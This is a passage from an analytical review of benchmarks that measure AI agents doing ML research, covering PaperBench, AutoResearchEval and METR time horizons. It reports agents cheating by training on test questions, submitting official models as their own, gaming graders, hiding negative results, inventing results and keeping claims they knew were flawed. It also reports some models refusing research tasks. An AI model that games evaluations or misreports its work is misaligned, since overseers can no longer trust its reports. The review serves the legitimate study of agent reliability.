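Agents sometimes beat a model's official version on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve its score on that benchmark. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting an official version as their own work. If either is detected, the run receives the untrained model's score.

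Newer models have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November 2026 results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four models that the agents train. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average score from 4.5 to 36.5, against 44.8 for the official version. That closes 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 across all four models. The improvement extends well beyond function calling. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 75.0 on school mathematics, where the official version scores 82.2, but it is still far behind on creative writing, at 13.6 against 49.2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.2 on writing but has a lower average. Kimi K3 failed completely on function calling but had the best coding result of these agents, so a buyer who cares about one target could easily choose the wrong agent by looking only at the average.

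Better scaffolds may raise these scores further. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that have already raised them by organizing the agent's work, for example with a structured search for training data.

### Where fast feedback is not enough

Agents can do worse than random search even on tasks with fast feedback, such as making a language model answer requests quickly. An agent can start a server, measure its speed and try other settings within minutes. *InferenceBench* gave 15 combinations of model and scaffold two hours and one H100 each to do this for Mistral-7B. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made it 8.08 times as fast as a plain baseline, compared with 4.05 times for the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. But trying vLLM settings at random for two hours made it 10.20 times as fast, and a standard search algorithm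 made it 11.53 times as fast.

The agents mentioned the relevant techniques in nearly all of their logs but tested very little. In the median two-hour run, the agent tried one set of non-default settings and spent the rest of the time repairing or remeasuring it. Some agents found a fast configuration and then lost it. Scoring each run by the best valid server it had at any point raises Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.89 to 7.77. More time didn't help the Claude models tested with longer limits. Opus 4.5 reached 3.37 after two hours and 3.24 after eight.

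Agents did worst with up to 64 requests arriving at once, where every agent averaged below vLLM's default settings. Speed under that load depends on how several settings interact, so changing one at a time gives misleading results.

The ranking is also very different from AutoLab's. Opus 4.7, run with Claude Code in both cases, leads AutoLab by a wide margin but came 13th of 15 here because only five of its 12 runs ended with a valid server. AutoLab's own task on serving a language model shows a similar reversal. Opus 4.6 scored zero on it in all three runs, and the two best models were Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, both in the lower half of the overall table.

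The claim that agents are good at optimization is well supported only for self-contained programs, where an agent can measure each change quickly and judge most changes separately. The evidence is weaker for training models, although the newest results there are much better, and weakest for systems in which settings interact and a late mistake can destroy the result. Slow feedback explains part of the difficulty with training but not the failures on serving.

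Those failures may be fairly easy to reduce. The researchers tried a prompt that told agents to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, record each result, and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. It didn't suggest any particular settings. Opus 4.7's score rose from 2.25 to 8.61, higher than any agent with the ordinary prompt but still below random search. GPT-5.4, which had been more reliable, improved only from 5.08 to 5.51.

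## Replication and open-ended research

An agent replicating a paper can't measure its progress after every change, as it could when speeding up a kernel, because it never sees the grading rubric. It has to decide for itself which experiments matter, whether its code follows the paper's method, and when to stop. In open-ended research, there is also no published answer. Scores on both kinds of task depend heavily on who grades the work and which parts they grade.

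### Scores on PaperBench

Each PaperBench rubric is a tree of requirements whose leaves are graded pass or fail. Each requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the paper's replication score.

A leaf's share of the score is therefore the product of the shares along its path from the root. Suppose one experiment has two thirds of a paper's weight, and half of the experiment's weight is split equally among ten results. Each result then counts for 1/30 of the score, and an agent that matched none of them but met every other requirement would still score 67%. Starace and colleagues wanted the rubrics to give partial credit like this so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

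In the first results, from April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored between 2.6% and 6.0%. In the logged runs, every model except Claude often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers then tried a scaffold that kept agents working until time ran out and prompted them to proceed in small steps. o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, so changing the prompt and stopping rule reversed their ranking. The agents' scripts for regenerating the papers' results ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, so few can have run substantial experiments.

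The eight people in the human baseline made three attempts at each of four papers, working on the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, these attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it compares their best attempt of three with o1's average. They could also use AI assistants.

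### Marking only the code

With the same papers, model and scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, which grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

Code-Dev also exaggerates progress. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results, in which the full score is 5 points plus 0.45 times the Code-Dev score, so a 10-point gain on Code-Dev corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points on the full benchmark. The fit is loose. The correlation is only 0.48, so Code-Dev scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores.

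Code-Dev scores can also change a great deal even when the model stays the same. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* tested o3-mini on five papers and kept the best of three attempts. The model scored 17.9% in a plain scaffold, 42.3% in PaperCoder (a scaffold designed for replicating papers), and 53.2% when PaperCoder could also consult a library of techniques and working code from related papers.

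The library helped much more with some papers than others. For DeepSeek-R1 in PaperCoder, it raised the score by 21.9 points on a paper about probabilistic inference but lowered it by 2.8 on one about reinforcement learning. Replacing the first paper in the subset with another like the second would have reduced the average gain from 8.1 points to 3.2.

### Replication in 2026

PaperBench scores from 2026 are hard to compare with the original 21.0% because the conditions have changed. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives agents a different GPU and 24 hours instead of 12, and grades their work with GPT-5.4 instead of o3-mini. A full evaluation under its grading setup costs about $832, which limits how often the researchers can repeat it.

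*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from outside machine learning, with 93 replication tasks made from papers in electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent has to use the field's own simulation software. Evaluators rerun its submission from scratch and grade only the results of that rerun.

The rubrics have three parts. Modelling covers the choice of assumptions and parameters, execution covers whether the simulation ran properly, and validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim. A task counts as a full reproduction if it scores above 90%. The table shows the six best of the ten configurations.

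| Model | Headline score | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Full reproductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% | 14.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% | 12.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% | 7.5% |

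The two Fable models refused 12% to 14% of the tasks, and Opus 5 did those tasks in their place.

GPT-6 Astra scores 73%, 59% or 14% for the same work, depending on what is counted. The choice of what to count also affects measured progress. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, both run in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, validation scores rose by 7.5 points and modelling scores by 2.9, while execution scores fell by 1.9. A benchmark that checked only whether simulations ran properly would therefore have shown no progress. Full reproductions rose from 9 to 13 of the 93 tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

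Across all ten configurations, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these were full reproductions. Average scores also varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. Agents might do better on machine learning papers, where they don't have to operate such specialised software.

Training can improve replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, a model trained for this purpose from a Qwen base model. Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 73% of tasks of the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from research areas absent from its training. It outperformed both at reproducing claims and running experiments in depth, but only matched Claude at implementing the method faithfully. These win rates measure how often Faraday did better than the other agents,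 not how complete the replications were.

Three other benchmarks fall between replication and open research. EXP-Bench takes experiments from 51 papers. In RExBench, agents implement 12 extensions of published work. MLRC-Bench uses research competitions and compares agents' solutions with the best human ones. In all three, the benchmark's makers still choose the problem.

### Open questions and fixed targets in one suite

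In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of research task in one suite, AutoResearchEval. They started with 5,878 papers and used a language model to extract what each field had believed and what remained unexplained. The agent sees only these two things, not the paper's claims or conclusion. They dropped papers that depended entirely on laboratory work, lacked public data or posed a question that one step could answer, and ended up with 100 tasks.

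Seventy of the 100 tasks are open-ended discovery tasks, in which the agent gets no signal of whether it is getting closer to an answer. In one, the agent must determine whether land surface temperature is a valid substitute for air temperature in studies of cities. The other 30 are target-anchored optimization tasks, which have a metric or a published record to beat, such as learning to solve differential equations from example data. Most of the tasks come from natural science and medicine, so they are only indirect evidence about machine learning research.

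Eight model-scaffold combinations each attempted every task once, with a four-hour limit. A judging agent then read the code, logs, data and reports from all 800 runs and labelled them using 45 failure patterns. The table shows some of these patterns, with separate figures for the models that had the fewest and the most failures overall.

| Failure | All runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
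| Finds a serious flaw but doesn't fix it | 82.5% | 84% | 92% |
| Overstates findings or hides negative results | 78.1% | 86% | 80% |
| Draws a conclusion the method doesn't support | 77.5% | 80% | 77% |
| Writes code that differs from the described method | 72.1% | 63% | 87% |
| Validates results circularly or takes a shortcut | 69.0% | 65% | 69% |
| Has program errors or numerical instability | 25.8% | 8% | 44% |
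| Invents results during analysis | 15.6% | 3% | 36% |

Fei and colleagues don't compare the two types of task, because the tasks differ in subject and in the kind of contribution they call for. Agents could also search the web on the open-ended tasks but not on the target-anchored ones. The published failure counts combine both types, but they still limit the possible rate for each. Agents left a serious flaw unfixed in 660 runs, and only 240 runs were on target-anchored tasks, so at least 420 of the 560 open-ended runs (75%) had this failure. So did at least 100 of the target-anchored runs (42%). Agents tuned a solution to the grader or used leaked answers in 81 runs, so they did this in at most 34% of the target-anchored runs.

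Engineering failures make up only 7.9% of the labels, but this understates them slightly because the taxonomy has 7 engineering patterns, compared with 12 or 13 in each of its other three groups. Engineering was still the agents' strongest area. The average engineering pattern occurred in 18% of runs, compared with 34% to 41% for the average pattern in the other groups.

In one run, an agent identified a flaw in its own work but did not fix it. The agent compared a simple model with a neural network for predicting the energy a building's heating and cooling would need, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that this made the headline finding "uninterpretable". It did not retrain the network or remove the claim from the top of its abstract.

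Target-anchored tasks led to a different kind of mistake. One score was the average improvement over a published record on six problems. An agent correctly identified the problem that was lowering its average, with a score of −12.1. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent switched to a problem where it had already beaten the record and raised its score there from 0.38 to 0.79, which moved the average only from −2.03 to −1.96.

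### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on open-ended machine learning research by giving it the questions of two unpublished papers. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a pretrained model for tables was given to learn from. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies.

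The original authors gave the agent's personas paper a 2 (reject) and its data-shift paper a 1 (strong reject) on a conference scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions, and the writing. The second reviewer said the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded, on far too little evidence, that no useful signal existed. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

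The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, fixed problems with rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, and later extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Training a model on a few harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the personas agent made the interesting finding that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

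The problems began when early experiments failed. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the 110 hours left before its original deadline on a paper about why they didn't work. When reviews by other AI models identified the weaknesses, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

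This closely resembles the most common failure in AutoResearchEval. The two studies seem to disagree about honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating and saw the agents give up attractive claims, whereas Fei and colleagues' judge found overstated claims or hidden negative results in 86% of Opus 4.8's runs. Much of the difference may come from their definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments, which wouldn't include a sweeping negative conclusion drawn from a few small tests. Fei and colleagues' judge would probably have marked such a conclusion as a failure.

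To check whether the scaffold had caused Opus 4.8's poor results, Kirgis and colleagues gave the data-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. But it found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, while Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

### Budgets, marking and missing baselines

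These low scores could reflect limited budgets as well as a lack of ability. The original authors worked on their questions for months and used far more computing time. But they also helped set the agents' budgets, choosing amounts they thought were enough for a substantial answer to one question. Both Opus 4.8 runs ended with more than half of their model credits unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. More money would probably not have helped the Opus runs much, and the GPT-5.6 Sol run needed better planning at least as much as more money.

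The four-hour limit in AutoResearchEval more plausibly explains some of the failures there. In one run, MiniMax-M3 tried to train a vision system that shows a robot how to grasp objects. It shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained for 12 rounds, compared with 139 in the published work. The system never grasped an object, and the agent concluded that the hypothesis was false. The limit may have forced the agent to scale down the experiment, but the agent was wrong to draw such a strong conclusion from it. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may have contributed to some of the failures they counted.

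Grading errors are another source of uncertainty. Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's automatic judge on attempts at five papers that people had already graded. Its grades matched theirs on 83% of items, and its F1 score, which combines the rates of false passes and missed passes, was also 0.83. Such errors can hide progress. If the judge misgraded 17% of the items that should pass and 17% of those that should fail, a true score of 20% would appear as 30% and a true score of 60% as 57%, shrinking a 40-point improvement to about 26 points. The real effect is probably smaller for weak agents, since o3-mini scored only 2.6% in the first results, and a judge that wrongly passed 17% of failed items would have given it a higher score.

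Some of AutoResearchEval's tasks also have an automatic score, which can be badly wrong. A DeepSeek agent received full marks for a report that described a check its code never ran. A Gemini agent's work was mostly sound but scored zero because two pairs of brackets were missing from its results file. The judging agent catches such cases by reading the code and logs.

The judging agent's instructions call for 25 to 40 problems in a normal run, and a checking program rejects reviews that list too few and requires more on the next attempt. The high failure rates in the table may therefore partly reflect this quota. Fei and colleagues had experts label 50 runs under the same rubric. The experts agreed with 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found 81% of the failures the experts reported. This suggests that most of the problems are real but doesn't show how serious they are.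 Differences between models are more informative than the absolute rates, since every model faced the same quota.

The expert reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study are more convincing on quality, but they cover only two projects and weren't blind. Still, the reviewers' main objections don't seem to come from bias, since the agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same ones and never recommended acceptance. That AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so its ability to recognise a good one is untested. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

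The largest gap in the evidence on open-ended work is the lack of a human baseline, since neither study gave people the same question, budget and deadline as the agents. Many researchers would fail to write a conference paper in six days, and a judge that had to find 25 problems in a published human study could probably find quite a few. The evidence shows that these agents fell short of the standard of a leading conference, but not how a person would have done under the same conditions.

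### Is the gap narrowing?

Agents have clearly improved at the parts of research that involve building and running things. When Kirgis and colleagues asked co-authors how the agents were likely to fail, nine of the eleven who answered wrongly expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also cite work showing that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

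Agents also seem to invent results less often than they used to. In *MLR-Bench*, an earlier test on open-ended machine learning topics, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. In AutoResearchEval, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3% of runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first also includes results that were real but invalid, and the tasks were different.

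Newer models may also be better at choosing experiments. The company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, and the company saw differences in which experiments the models chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But the task has a fixed metric, and no run produced a fundamentally new method, as the successful techniques all resembled published ones.

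Agents show less improvement in how they respond to evidence against their own conclusions. Opus 4.8 left serious flaws unfixed in 84% of runs, about as often as the much weaker GPT-5 mini (87%). Yet it had program errors or numerical instability in only 8% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-5 mini, and made up citations or experimental steps in its reports in 14%, compared with 66%. A benchmark suite would therefore show a large difference between these two models if it measured engineering, but almost none if it measured self-correction.

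The rate of progress on open-ended research is harder to estimate than the level of performance, because none of these evaluations has scored several generations of models on the same questions with the same expert reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues tested two models, both of which now have stronger successors. They could not properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models.

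## Time horizons and their dependence on the task set

A rate of progress is easiest to estimate when many generations of models attempt the same tasks. METR's time-horizon series, which includes models from as early as 2019, is the best-known attempt to do this. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Both the horizon and its growth rate depend on which tasks METR includes, even though the horizon is measured in human time. Within METR's own collection, the growth rate is fairly stable and the horizons are less so, but both vary widely across different kinds of work.

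### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

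log[p / (1 − p)] = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. An agent with α = 3.5 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the odds of success are four to one, which for this agent is about 19 minutes.

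Because the curve has only two parameters, a change at one end affects the other. METR (2026) acknowledges that an agent can get better at the tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon. If α fell to 3 and β to 0.4, for example, the 50% horizon would rise to 181 minutes, but the 80% horizon would fall to 16 minutes.

METR estimates the growth rate by taking the models that set a new record and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date. The slope gives the doubling time.

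The length of a task only partly determines whether an agent can do it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If length alone set the chance of success, repeated attempts at a task would all have had the same outcome about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on which two-hour tasks the suite contains.

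METR also has to decide how much each task counts. Many of its tasks belong to families of similar problems, and it weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task that has no similar ones. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally, either of which would also have been reasonable.

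### The task sets

The first version of the task set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, taken from RE-Bench, from a larger METR collection called HCAST, and from a new group of short software tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most took people eight hours or less. Only 14 took eight hours or more.

The domains were unevenly spread across these lengths. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time contained 14 tasks, most of them in cybersecurity or machine learning engineering. With so few tasks, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post adds that AI companies were training their models on these kinds of work.

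A difference in domain between short and long tasks could distort the trend even if no company trained for the test. Suppose agents can handle cybersecurity tasks four times as long as software tasks, and both horizons double every six months. Each horizon then doubles six times in three years. If all the short tasks were software and all the long ones cybersecurity, the measured horizon would double eight times, or once every 4.5 months, even though agents had improved no faster. In METR's suite, the domain mix changes only partly with task length, so any such effect should be smaller.

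In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. It also revised 53 tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, or that had poor time estimates. In the new version, 31 tasks take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

The table shows how the new version changed the 50% horizons of some of the models METR tested on both.

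| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 6.9 in a year instead of 4.6. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its previous results for the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

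Part of the change since 2023 comes from the choice of models, because version 1.1 covers 14 models and the first version covered 33. But the difference remains when the models are the same. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new ones. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this made little difference for the three models it ran on the new tasks with both programs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

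METR's confidence interval for its earlier doubling-time estimate, 129 to 211 days, is meant to cover the results that an entirely new set of tasks might give. The new estimate of 131 days is barely inside it, even though two thirds of the tasks in version 1.1 were also in version 1.0. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 shared tasks and warns against treating the two versions as independent replications. A set with no tasks in common with version 1.0 could well have changed the estimate more.

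### Running out of long tasks

Models soon became too capable for version 1.1 to measure well. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because the model always failed so few tasks, METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was.

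The results also became more sensitive to the details of the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

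Harder tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to make. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. Cotra also doubts that the idea of a time horizon still works for very long tasks. A single bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a software project that takes months can usually be split into pieces that take a few weeks or less. An agent that could reliably do the pieces, and keep good records between them, might complete projects far longer than its measured horizon. METR excludes the most obvious cases by requiring a task to be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

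### METR's update of November 2026

METR published results from a new set of tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold per year. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Many of these tasks would take people far longer than the original tasks.

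A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between the two recent estimates from version 1.1, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It is therefore not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and a cruder calculation from one hour to 27 in about 20 months gives a slightly slower rate of one doubling every 4.2 months. But the one-hour figure comes from the old tasks and the 27-hour figure from harder ones, which may explain the difference.

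The change of tasks also makes forecasts hard to check. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised this to more than 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks METR was then using. The November figure is close to the January guess, but METR measured it on a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that the later guess was wrong.

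Kinniment and colleagues also compared the models' work directly with skilled people's. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the people. This is a clear advance on METR's 2024 RE-Bench experiments, in which people overtook the agents when both had more time. In METR's earlier tests, though, the people had not worked on the projects before, so they were more like new hires than experienced staff.

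The new tasks also include some that need judgment. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers score. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

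The same summary says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem to conflict, but they may refer to different standards, since a design can be acceptable without being one that METR would use. Either way, models have improved at this task, and Kinniment and colleagues report progress on hard-to-score tasks in general. This progress is hard to convert into a doubling time. Calculating a time horizon requires tasks that an agent either passes or fails, and the time a person spends on a philosophical argument is a poor measure of how hard the argument is to judge well.

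### Doubling times in other domains

METR looked at other kinds of work in 2025 by estimating time-horizon trends for nine benchmarks. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Over two years, a horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months, almost 800-fold if it doubles every 2.5 months, and less than threefold if it doubles every 17 months.

The length of the time horizon also varied a great deal between domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in two domains grow at the same rate, the domain with the shorter horizon stays behind by a constant amount of time. With a doubling time of four months, a domain whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is about 27 months behind. If its horizon also grows more slowly, the lag keeps increasing.

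A time horizon may not mean much for some kinds of work. When METR applied the method to questions about videos, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and others that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR regards the exponential growth in several domains as support for its main result. In Transformer, an online publication about AI, one critic objects that these benchmarks share many flaws. Several rely on guesses about how long people would take, many of their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. This is a good reason not to count nine benchmarks as nine independent confirmations. But the shared flaws don't account for the differences between the benchmarks, which matter more for studying the task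 mix.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether progress has sped up, using four measures: its own Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's version 1.1 time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on each measure and checked how well they predicted the next six months of results.

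Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines described them best, with reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

This result supports only limited conclusions, even though WeirdML is the only one of the four that consists entirely of machine learning. Epoch AI points out that WeirdML gives models just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and that companies have not focused their training on such conditions. Research agents usually have tools and many more attempts. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

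The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so companies can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way. Lewis objects that new benchmarks could have caused the apparent acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. This objection applies less to METR's measure, because version 1.1 uses essentially the same tasks for every model since 2023.

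### Statistical checks on the trend

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1 by replacing log₂ t with a curve that can bend but never slopes downward. They found that difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range but hardly changes between two and 30 minutes. An agent that can do three-minute tasks is therefore already close to doing 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement.

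To check that the bend wasn't due to chance, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Part of the horizon's growth may have come from crossing this flat region, but METR's line still seems to be a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even where its conversion into human time is inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's original horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why tasks longer than the current ones, which take up to about 30 hours, should follow the same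 pattern.

METR also treats its human times as exact, a weakness that *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined. Some tasks had few or no successful human attempts, and METR ignores the failed ones. Including the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower all horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

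The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on the slope of the trend in log horizon over time. If every human time is too short by a factor k, every model's log horizon is too low by log₂ k, and the slope stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose METR happened to recruit stronger people for harder tasks, so that the true time for an ordinary specialist is the measured time in minutes raised to the power 1.1. A task measured at one minute would still take one minute, but a task measured at 1,000 minutes would take about 2,000. All the log horizons would be 1.1 times as large, so the doubling time would be 9% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the available data and has asked METR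 for more.

In 2025, METR found that time horizons doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, than on its own tasks. METR thought annotators had underestimated the time needed for easier tasks by more than for harder ones, which would widen the gap between their estimated lengths and may have made progress look faster.

A well-measured past trend can also be a poor predictor of future progress. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to version 1.1. The curves match the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

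### Why the trend may not carry over

These checks change the human times, the shape of the curve or the weight of each task, but they all use METR's tasks. They can show that agents have improved rapidly on those tasks, but not that they have improved equally fast on others. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume, without testing, that the tasks are representative of real work.

Two findings give reason to doubt that they are, beyond the differences from real work that METR lists. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their results dropped substantially in later work when METR judged the whole solution instead of relying on automatic tests. These findings affect the level of the time horizon more clearly than its growth rate. If agents always did half as well on messy work, the horizon on that work could still double just as often.

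The rate of progress would differ across task sets if its cause were specific to the tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check many answers quickly, and tasks that can be checked this way are also easy to include in a benchmark. Models trained on programming and machine learning problems will improve fastest at those, and METR's horizons will correctly reflect the improvement. This training may help much less with choosing a research direction, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

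Time horizons have grown fast in several software and reasoning domains, so the trend is unlikely to be peculiar to METR's tasks. Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. But it is unknown how well the trend holds for judgment tasks. No series for those tasks is comparable in length or quality to the one for software, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

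## What laboratories report about agents in their own research

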